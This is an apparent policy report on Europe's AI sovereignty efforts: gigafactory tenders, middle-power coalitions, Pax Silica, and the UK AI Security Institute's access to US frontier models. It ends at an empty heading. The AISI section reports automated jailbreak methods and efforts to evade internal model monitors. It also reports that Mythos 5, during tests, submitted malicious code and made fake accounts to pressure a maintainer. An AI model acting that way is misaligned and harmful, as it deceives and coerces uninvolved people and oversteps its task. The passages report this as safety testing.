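Bidders for the AI gigafactories originally had until 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was less serious than it sounds, because consortia often submit on the last day and three weeks remained.

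The next delay is better evidence of divided powers. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funding (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). At the end of the month it gave bidders for the other lot, which includes Spain's bid, until 30 December. Meanwhile, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed the consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products.

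The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. EuroHPC expects the sites to start operating within eighteen months of selection, so the first could open in the second half of 2028 if there are no further delays.

Deutsche Telekom, one of the most likely German bidders, complains about the commercial terms, not about politics. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, told reporters in November that he had expected public buyers to guarantee 30–35% of a site's use, which is roughly what the EU and the participating states can commit between them. Because that share applies only to the computing equipment, he put the real guarantee at 10–15%. Operators would also have to keep 60% of their capacity free for public bodies, and some of it would sit idle. Bernhard says in *Ausverkauft* that the company's investors could not finance this at present.

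Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich, which opened in February and cost about €1 billion, has sold out. The company is now spending nearly €250 million more to double the number of chips there, without waiting for the EU.

#### How small the programme is

The full €30 billion is about $34 billion at the exchange rate that McNeil (2026) uses in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Brookings expects the five American companies to spend more than $700 billion this year. At that rate, they would take about eighteen days to spend $34 billion and about fourteen hours to spend the equivalent of the €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* puts the 2026 budget of each of the largest cloud companies at around $180 billion.

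American companies are also building in Europe. On one day in November 2025, Microsoft and Google committed more than €14 billion to data centres in Portugal and Germany, according to Mobile Europe. They may also become important customers of the gigafactories, because the tender allows large foreign cloud companies to act as anchor customers in the early years. The services they run there may not have to meet the programme's sovereignty conditions. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm for the hardware.

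### Borrowing and spending together

National leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told them Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, as Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported. Investment in the gigafactories would cover 6% of that sum, mostly with private money.

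Two weeks later, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented an equally ambitious blueprint to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026). Europe 2031 set the same target for 2031, nearly three times the share it forecast. The envoy can recommend such a target, but national governments would have to provide most of the public money and speed up permits.

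Brookings proposes a "European Strategic AI Bond", which would let the EU borrow on behalf of all its members. The money is probably available. A 2023 International Monetary Fund staff paper argued that investor demand for a common European safe asset was strong enough for the EU to issue a good deal of new debt without raising overall borrowing costs.

All 27 EU governments must approve the long-term budget, which will next run from 2028 to 2034. They must also all approve any new source of EU revenue, which each country then has to ratify. One government can therefore hold up a plan that the other 26 support, or ask for something unrelated in return for its approval. The EU does not yet have a new revenue source large enough to support another big borrowing programme.

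The legal grounds for EU borrowing to fund AI are also open to dispute. The treaties require the EU to balance its budget. In 2020 it borrowed for the pandemic recovery as an exceptional, temporary response to an emergency, and Germany's constitutional court accepted this in 2022 partly because the programme had a fixed purpose and an end date. A government or taxpayer could argue in court that catching up in AI is ordinary industrial policy with no obvious end.

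The EU begins repaying that pandemic debt in 2028. In its July 2025 budget proposal, the Commission set aside about €24 billion a year for repayment, six times what the gigafactories are due to get from the EU over the whole budget period. Brookings expects the EU to refinance much of the debt, which would ease the pressure on its budget but leave less room to borrow for anything else.

Loans to governments would be easier to arrange. In 2025 the Council, where national governments vote, created SAFE, a €150 billion defence loan programme, by qualified majority, using an emergency article in the treaties. The European Parliament challenged the choice of article in court because it left Parliament without a vote. A similar programme for AI could help a country that wants a data centre but pays high interest on its own borrowing. It would do little for a shared laboratory, because each government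 has to repay what it borrows and would want the money spent at home.

### How much fragmentation explains

Brookings describes "nationalist fragmentation" as Europe's deeper problem. National budget procedures have delayed the AI gigafactories, and competition for sites has made them smaller than they could be. France initially held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica. But much of Europe's weakness would remain even if its governments agreed on everything.

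The UK is a useful comparison because a single government controls its trade, export licences, energy policy and budget. It also has a larger venture capital market than any EU country. Yet it has similar trouble with electricity, also depends on American companies, and did not get an exemption in June. This shows that unity is not enough, though it may still help the EU, whose economy is much larger than the UK's.

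South Korea better supports the argument that fragmentation is to blame. According to science ministry figures cited by Brookings, the country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. South Korea's economy is less than half the size of Germany's. A government programme has made Korean consortia compete for support under one set of rules. However, none of the eight models matched the leading American models.

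#### Money, electricity and delay

Europe's capital markets are shallow partly because they are fragmented. Europeans save a lot but keep much of it in bank deposits, and 27 sets of tax and insolvency law make it harder to invest across borders. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, estimated in a 2024 report for the EU that about €300 billion of European savings goes abroad every year, mostly to the United States. A true single market for capital would help companies such as Mistral, but it would not by itself persuade investors to back a half-empty data centre. Open Future cites a Commission assessment that operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. This suggests that Europe is also short of large customers of its own.

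Expensive electricity has less influence on where companies build than headlines suggest. Höttges said that neither land nor power was the main constraint on a German gigafactory, and Microsoft and Google invested in Germany despite its electricity prices. Siemens has blamed EU regulation for pushing its AI spending abroad, but that complaint concerns rules common to the whole EU rather than differences between national rules.

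Late awareness is harder to dismiss as a cause. The leaders' discussion in Dublin came almost four years after ChatGPT launched and five months after the Fable shutdown. Delay is particularly harmful in this field because computing capacity grows so quickly. At the growth rate that Bogaart and colleagues report, the amount the world adds each quarter rose almost fourfold in the seventeen months between the gigafactory announcement and the tender. Divided powers explain some of that delay, but the Commission was responsible for writing the criteria that it kept postponing.

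#### Defence, and the times the EU did act together

The EU rarely threatens Washington, mainly because it relies on American defence. Trade is the clearest example, because the Commission negotiates for all member states, so divisions among them should matter less. It still accepted a 15% American tariff in July 2025 without retaliating, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said afterwards that the deal was also about security and Ukraine. Divisions may also have weakened the EU's response, since Germany and Italy were keener than France on a quick settlement.

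Of the two American restrictions on AI, the chip rule of January 2025 split the member states, while the Fable order of June 2026 affected all 27 alike. If division were the main reason for a weak response, the EU should have reacted more strongly the second time. Instead, Virkkunen repeated her January 2025 statement almost word for word.

The EU has been much tougher with others. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU governments agreed unanimously on broad export controls. Calcara describes how they worked with Washington on a common list of goods that Russia's arms industry needed, such as microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools. Many European companies lost business, and some countries lost far more than others. But the danger was obvious to nearly everyone, and the United States was on the same side.

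The EU's vaccine export controls during the pandemic are an even closer parallel to withholding chip-making machines. In January 2021, when vaccines were scarce, the Commission required manufacturers to get permission before exporting them. National authorities issued the permits, but the Commission had to agree. That March, Italy stopped 250,000 doses from going to Australia. The Anti-Coercion Instrument could support a similar system for EUV machines, but withholding them from the United States would be riskier because, unlike Australia, it has troops defending Europe and chips that Europe needs.

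## Why middle powers do not yet bargain together

The EU depends too heavily on American defence and American chips to bargain hard on its own. A coalition with countries outside the EU might do better, because it would control more of what American AI companies need and its members could share the harm from any retaliation. Governments have signed several AI agreements with one another in 2026, but none of those governments is known to have offered or withheld anything as part of such a coalition.

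### The proposal to pool assets

Under one proposal, seven countries would pool their AI assets and ask Washington for access to frontier models in return. The Netherlands would contribute lithography, South Korea high-bandwidth memory, Japan chip-making equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and the UK talent and security expertise. The venture capitalist Judith Dada sketched the idea in The Economist after the Fable shutdown, and guywj developed it in response to Leicht's plan for an allied frontier model.

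The Dutch, Korean and Japanese contributions fit together because they all help make the same product. High-bandwidth memory sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, and two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film before ASML's machines print on them. ASML's machines are already hard to replace, so the main benefit of bargaining together would be greater resilience to retaliation, which the Netherlands lacks. Washington would have to punish several allies at once, and they could compensate one another.

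The other contributions are weaker. If Germany withheld factory data, an American developer would hardly notice for months. Canadian energy has already failed once as leverage. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sells to three American states, then suspended it the next day after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. The coalition's threat would therefore depend mostly on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which would probably suffer most of the retaliation, while all seven members shared the reward. The Dutch face the same problem inside the EU.

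guywj argues that the coalition is worth trying first because the assets already exist, whereas a joint model would cost about $500 billion and might not work. If the coalition won access, its members would save that money. If it broke up, they would have learned cheaply that they could not hold together. And if it worked only for a while, they could use the same institutions to build a model later. guywj accepts that the United States might pick off the members one by one, but points out that Leicht's project faces the same danger.

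The saving in public spending is real, although American tariffs on Korean cars or Japanese machinery could also cost a great deal. It is less certain that the coalition could later build a model. Leicht expects a joint model to start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or the UK would join reliably. But a bargaining coalition needs Japan and South Korea from the start. A failed attempt to bargain would also alert Washington, which could then restrict the chips needed for a joint model.

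### How one separate deal could break the coalition

Such a group is fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the coalition wins access worth 100 to each of its seven members if all of them stay, and nothing if anyone leaves. If one government believes that each of the other six is 90% likely to stay, and that they decide independently, it should expect all six to stay with a probability of 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. Staying is then worth about 53 on average, so a separate American offer worth more than that is tempting, even though every member would get 100 if nobody left.

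The same arithmetic gives the United States an advantage. If a concession costs it as much as the concession is worth to the recipient, satisfying all seven members would cost 700, while buying off one would cost little more than 53. Each government also knows that the others are making the same calculation, which makes it doubt that they will stay. If the estimated chance that each partner will stay falls from 90% to 80%, the value of staying falls to 26.

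Binding commitments would help. Leicht suggests that the members of a joint model project commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a way a defector could not reverse. A bargaining coalition could ask each member for a deposit, which the member would lose by leaving but get back if others broke up the group. The deposit would make leaving more expensive and give each government more confidence that the others will stay.

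| Assumption | Chance of success if this member stays | A separate deal tempts it if worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner is 80% likely to stay | 26% | 26 |
| Each partner is 90% likely to stay | 53% | 53 |
| 90%, and a member that leaves loses a deposit of 30 | 53% | 83 |
| 98%, with the same deposit | 89% | 119 |
| 90%, no deposit, but the coalition can survive one departure | 89% | 89 |

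If members have made the deposit and their partners are 98% likely to stay, Washington would have to offer a member more than the whole joint prize is worth to that member to get it to leave. But governments can deposit money much more easily than export policy, because ASML and SK Hynix are private companies and a new minister can change a licensing decision. A common fund to compensate members for retaliation might be the most practical deposit.

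The example leaves out several factors. Real decisions aren't independent, since one departure would encourage others, while another shutdown like June's might unite the members. Members also differ in importance, and the coalition could lose Norway more easily than the Netherlands. American retaliation would lower the value of staying, but a separate deal may not last, as the UK found when Washington brought food standards into talks on the two countries' technology agreement. Some benefits would also reach countries that never joined, as the worldwide return of Fable 5 did, so a government that expects others to win such a concession has a reason to stay out.

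### What Washington can offer and threaten

Leicht imagines the United States offering one close ally, most likely the UK, large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He doubts anyone could count on the ally to refuse. So far Washington has been less generous. The UK sought its own exemption in June and got nothing.

In trade, though, middle powers have repeatedly made separate deals with the United States. In May 2025 the UK accepted a 10% American tariff on most goods. Japan, the EU and South Korea then each settled at 15% within nine days of one another in July. The UK's lower rate is a fair argument for negotiating alone, although the United States had less reason to press the UK, with which it had no large trade deficit. Japan also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, mostly through loans and guarantees. That is more than Leicht's estimate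 of the cost of an entire allied AI project. In October 2025 Japan and South Korea both signed technology agreements with the United States similar to the UK's.

Washington could also punish countries for joining. According to Brookings, it might attach licence conditions to advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use Section 232, which lets a president restrict imports on national-security grounds. It might also use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part.

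This last risk matters most to Japan and South Korea. Both host tens of thousands of American troops and rely on American nuclear weapons to deter China and North Korea. Neither belongs to a regional alliance like NATO that could partly replace the United States. The UK has its own nuclear weapons, but it draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, and it relies on the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American officials would not need to mention this dependence during a dispute over AI for it to have an effect. Leicht thinks these attitudes could change, since relations with Washington can deteriorate quickly, as Canada's have.

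### Rival companies and rival projects

The companies that own the assets often compete with each other. If the Dutch government held back ASML's older DUV machines, Japan's Nikon and Canon could take some of the orders. If South Korea restricted sales of memory chips, the American company Micron would gain customers. German and Japanese robot makers are unlikely to share the factory data that distinguishes their products.

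Canada and Norway compete for many of the same data centres. Canada would find it hard to turn American investors away, because Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single site in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Refusing such projects would deprive Canadian regions of jobs and tax revenue, and might send the investment to Norway.

Governments are also backing separate AI projects, such as Japan's Noetra, South Korea's competing consortia and France's Mistral. Brookings suggests linking them through binding procurement agreements, in which each government promises to buy from companies in the other countries, for example for hospitals or power grids. The companies would get dependable customers and data from real use. Procurement would also be another kind of deposit, because a Korean supplier with a ten-year contract in Germany would have a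 reason to lobby against leaving the group.

Even supporters of a middle-power coalition disagree about whether it should threaten anyone. Unlike guywj, Brookings argues that allies should make American dependence on their lithography and memory more visible but not use it to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

### Pax Silica

Most of the proposed coalition already belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025 to reduce dependence on China. Its declaration is not legally binding. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the members in June included every country on Dada's list except Canada.

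| Date | Who joined |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel |
| By late January 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| By 1 June 2026 | Greece, Finland and Sweden |
| Late June 2026 | Nine more, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands |

By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity.

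The EU joined late partly because of France. Paulic's *Semiconductors* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors failed to authorise negotiations on 27 March because France would have voted against. The French government feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and give the United States too much control over its governance. It later said that seven other countries had taken the same position (Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026)).

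Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join Pax Silica and present a united front to Washington, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Several member states had already joined or were considering it, so the EU risked having no common position. The Commission eventually reassured the doubters that the declaration was not binding and that member states would help steer the EU's participation. Their ambassadors approved it on 3 June without discussion.

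A Commission official then travelled to Washington and signed on 23 June (Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026)). The models were still off, eleven days after the Fable order. The EU had decided to sign before the shutdown, but it could still have applied mild pressure by withholding its signature from the non-binding text. The Commission is not known to have asked for anything in return, although it was seeking talks with the White House about access that same week.

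The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that Washington might object to a separate coalition. Reuters (2026) reported that the department had addressed it to all 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. Kazakhstan had alarmed officials by joining both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation, and one American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". A group formed to withhold chip-making machines from American suppliers would conflict with American expectations much more clearly than the joint projects that worry Brookings.

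The penalty in the draft is exclusion from Pax Silica, but a rich country would so far lose little by being excluded. Members can take part in shared investments, but the projects that the initiative's American head, Jacob Helberg, listed in June were small or specialised. They included a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). A Japanese or British minister would worry more about how American displeasure might affect defence or trade.

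### What middle powers have signed with one another

Canada has done the most to promote cooperation among middle powers, and its trade war with the United States gives it a strong motive. At Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries should avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. He recommended coalitions that change from issue to issue, "with partners who share enough common ground to act together" (quoted in Hague 2026). But such coalitions are easier to join than to hold together under pressure, because each member can stay out of the disputes that would harm it most.

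In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, offered to work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not be seen as weakening the UK's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Her offer concerned expertise in testing models, and she did not suggest that the group should bargain for access to them.

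The agreements since then have mostly followed that pattern. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented his country's alliance with Germany at a conference in September. That month he also convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety. Agreements with the UK and a declaration in Paris followed in the autumn.

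| Arrangement | Participants | What they agreed | Shared money, procurement or export policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security partnership, October 2026 | Canada and the UK | Share information, work on standards, explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests | None announced |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with companies and non-profits | Develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive results | None |
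| Critical minerals alliance, from 2025 | The G7 countries and Australia | Diversify supply and create a buyers' club | More than $5 billion of expected investment |
| SAFE defence loans, which Canada joined in February 2026 | EU members and Canada | Buy military equipment together | €150 billion of loans and joint procurement |

Canada's partnership with the UK could make both countries better at evaluating AI models. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) also describes plans to share sensitive information through Five Eyes channels. Because the United States belongs to Five Eyes, it would be awkward for the two countries to use those channels to plan a negotiation against it.

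The UK, Germany, Japan and South Korea were not among the first governments to sign the Paris declaration, although it remains open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as signatories alongside the governments. This makes sense for an agreement on safety tests, which need the developers' help, but a bargaining coalition would have to negotiate with those same companies.

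Middle powers have gone further in other fields, where they have put up money or agreed to buy together. The minerals alliance includes a buyers' club, but the United States belongs to the alliance as a G7 member, so it is no precedent for bargaining with Washington. The EU's SAFE programme is a better precedent, because it is meant to reduce reliance on American weapons. Canada agreed to pay a €10 million entry fee, according to the Canadian broadcaster CJME. The UK's talks to join collapsed because the two sides could not agree on its fee, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Joins EU Defense Procurement Fund as First Non-European Partner*. If the EU and the UK could not agree on a fee for a defence programme with obvious benefits, they would probably find it harder to divide the uncertain costs of American retaliation.

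No agreement in the table commits its members to a common export policy on AI. Pax Silica comes closest by encouraging members to coordinate controls, but those controls are directed against China.

### The case for joining the American-led group

Some governments may reasonably conclude that they would get more from Washington as partners than as members of a rival coalition. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls this approach alignment and gives the United Arab Emirates as its example. The Emirates stopped pursuing full technological independence, offered money and energy, and obtained large data-centre investments and access to advanced American models. Alignment is also quicker than building a coalition, but it leaves the junior partner with few options if the larger one changes its priorities.

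The US government is also trying to make siding with it attractive. In February it invited partner countries to join its AI exports programme through a "National Champions Initiative" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). A national AI company that gets business this way will not want its government to put that business at risk.

Pax Silica also addresses a danger that some members consider more urgent than losing access to an American model. China dominates the supply of many critical minerals and restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Chatham House argues that pooling works best when countries face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. But Japan and South Korea worry most about China, while France and Canada have more reason to worry about dependence on the United States. The June shutdown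 affected them all but did not remove that difference.

Within Europe, supporters of joining argued that the EU could shape Pax Silica's rules from inside, while critics expected membership to lock Europe into American technology and export controls (The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*). China may not be a safer supplier, since Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading AI models.

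Alignment did not protect anyone in June, which is the main weakness in the case for it. The UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel had belonged to Pax Silica since its founding six months earlier, and they lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. Defenders of alignment can answer that Pax Silica concerns supply chains and never promised access to models. If so, its members have given Washington their cooperation on chips and minerals without settling their access to models, the issue that matters most to their AI users.

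Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected the controls to increase demand for Chinese open-weight models and for AI sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). That prospect gives the United States some reason to treat its partners better and gives the partners a way to bargain without threatening chip production.

Middle powers could bargain together within Pax Silica. Helberg told IANS that he wanted the initiative to be "a two-way street", with members helping to set its priorities. Members could jointly ask for advance warning of controls on models and for the same treatment as American organisations when access returns, in exchange for closer cooperation on export controls against China. This would demand less than guaranteed access, and Washington would find it harder to dismiss as a rival initiative. Japan, South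 Korea, the UK and the EU would still have to make the request together and refuse separate answers.

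## What British expertise has and has not secured

No coalition of middle powers has yet won its members access to an American model. The UK has got further by itself, because its government can test frontier models better than almost any other government can. British ministers and their supporters believe this expertise gives AI companies and allies a reason to share models with the UK early and to listen to its views on how to govern them. AISI did get several models before their release in 2026, but the US government interrupted the arrangement in September just by asking two companies to hold back.

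### The case for being useful

In July 2026, as Andy Burnham became prime minister, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that countries had a narrow window to "shape AI or get shaped by it". In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argue that AISI is the UK's best means of shaping AI. They compare its work to crash-testing a car. They report that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that spring, which let it look for dangers before the models reached the country's critical infrastructure.

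Cavanaugh and Singer argue that the same expertise gives the UK a voice abroad. AISI brought together more than 100 specialists to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments. They also credit AISI, too generously, with an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems for customers. A government survey counted about the same number of people in 2024, when AISI was a year old, and only 84 of the 524 firms in the survey specialised in the work.

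*The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an essay by Coleman and Lawrence for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, calls safety capability Britain's "main strategic leverage". "Leverage" is a strong word, because a developer gains something by letting AISI test a model but loses little by refusing. Coleman and Lawrence nearly concede this when they write that even privileged access depends on politics in Washington.

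### What AISI offers a developer

Most governments could do little with access to an unreleased model, but AISI has tracked the cyberattack skills of AI models since 2023 and has built its own tests for them. One set contains 95 short tasks, such as breaking a code or finding a flaw in a website, at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to chain many steps together as a real attacker would. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

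A developer can run similar tests on its own models, but not on a competitor's unreleased ones. AISI can give several companies' models the same tasks. On its hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%. A company learns from such results whether a dangerous skill is unique to its own model or is appearing across the industry.

AISI also attacks the defences around a model. In February it published an automated way of producing jailbreaks that, by its own account, defeat the best-protected systems. In July it described how its staff try to get past the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which should give it a better idea of what hostile states are attempting than a private tester would have. It has also had time to earn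 the companies' trust, having opened an office in San Francisco in 2024 and tested Anthropic and OpenAI models jointly with its American counterpart later that year.

This expertise goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that forecast too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The article also reports that a newer version of Mythos has since completed all of AISI's attack simulations. AISI has to keep building harder tests, because a test that the best model always passes can't show how much better the next model is.

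AISI has also made a serious mistake. During its tests in July 2026, models took actions against uninvolved real people. In the worst case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No one was harmed, and AISI published a report and tightened its security. But the EU is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic over similar failures, and a developer could reasonably ask how safe its next model would be with AISI.

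### Access to Mythos and other models, April to October 2026

The UK started well ahead of the EU, then lost part of its lead when Washington intervened.

| Date (2026) | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI publishes its test of Mythos Preview | No early access |
| Early June | AISI helps to probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Anthropic offers access to Mythos |
| 12–30 June | US export controls apply; accounts of AISI's access conflict | The controls block the offered access |
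| July | AISI is testing Mythos 5 | Still waiting |
| Early September | AISI does not get Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI gives it GPT-6 Astra before release | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, starts testing Mythos 5 |
| 24–25 September | A British official confirms that the White House asked for a hold on new models | ENISA still has no access to Mythos 5.1 |
| 11–12 October | Washington drops the request | No reported change |

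#### Whether AISI lost access in June

Coleman and Lawrence write that the June controls cut AISI off. This fits the terms of the order, which covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. But accounts conflict. AISI's publications list mentions no interruption, though an institute that relies on American goodwill would have little reason to advertise one. If AISI did lose access to Mythos 5, it had regained it by July, when the incident with the fake accounts took place. No one disputes that the UK lost commercial access.

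#### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had given the model to comparable American organisations but not to AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes this as the first time AISI had been absent from the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials suspected that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration.

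Firmer evidence for that suspicion came two weeks later. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models because "they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

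The request is confirmed, and it probably played a role in the decision of 1 September, though this has not been established. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give others access, including foreign partners. But Anthropic has never given a reason for leaving AISI out, and it declined to comment to Politico.

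Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos 5.1 because AISI had just published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5's fake accounts, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not link the two. AISI had also caught OpenAI's agents misbehaving, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra, so resentment alone is an unlikely cause. Concern about the security of AISI's test systems is harder to rule out, because AISI did not describe its improvements until 1 October.

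GPT-6 Astra is also hard to reconcile with the American official's claim of a uniform policy. Either American officials had already checked that model, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested. On 22 September the two companies launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated these launches as a second setback for AISI within the month, though neither company had answered his questions.

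#### The reversal in October

Washington dropped its request within three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access, and credited lobbying by Narayan. He confirmed the change in a speech the next day. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also credited a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

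The Trump administration was becoming more willing to oversee AI at the time, which may have helped him. Its AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted.

### Expertise, law and Washington's consent

The comparison between AISI and the EU in April suggests that expertise earns access, but the UK's closer intelligence partnership with the United States could also explain the difference. Canada and Australia also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and have AI safety institutes. If Cavanaugh and Singer are right that AISI was the only foreign body to get early access to Mythos, neither country got it, so being a trusted ally was not enough. AISI's greater size and longer record probably made the difference, although its existing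 agreements with the companies and its office near their headquarters may have mattered as much as its skill.

In September, OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra with AISI while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, although AISI's ability was the same in both cases. AISI regained its access in October once Washington agreed, with no improvement in its expertise and no change in British law. Expertise may persuade a company to share a model, but only if the American government allows the company to do so.

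The contribution of the EU's legal powers is harder to judge. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about a month after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers, and possible fines give a company a motive to be helpful. But Anthropic had made its offer in early June, before those powers took effect, and talks had been going on for months. ENISA also received a model that AISI had been testing since July at the latest. Any access the law helped secure was to an older model than the one the UK was complaining about.

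A single sequence of events is not enough to separate these influences, because they changed together. The UK had strong testers, close ties to Washington and no AI law, while the EU had weaker testers, a more difficult relationship with the Trump administration and an AI law. Two American companies made all the decisions within about six months, during which their government changed its position more than once. The influences would be easier to distinguish if the UK made testing compulsory, or if the EU built an institute as capable as AISI and asked for the same models.

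Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects Washington to tighten its control. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start", and thinks it unserious to base a British AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years. He thinks the United States sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see foreign institutes that test its models as trying to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal is, so far, only weak evidence against his view.

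His argument would be stronger if the American government could do AISI's work itself, which it is trying to do. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it published neither the document nor its measures. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI still has more capacity than its American counterpart.

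The American centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff, who belong to a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims might therefore value a British verdict more. The White House's involvement could also make AISI's access less secure, because people there asked for the September hold.

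AISI's access also does less for the country than its supporters sometimes imply. It gives the government early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, and a chance to point out flaws before a model is launched. It does not entitle a British bank or software company to use that model, and in June it did not help any of them keep access to Fable 5.

### Two different problems

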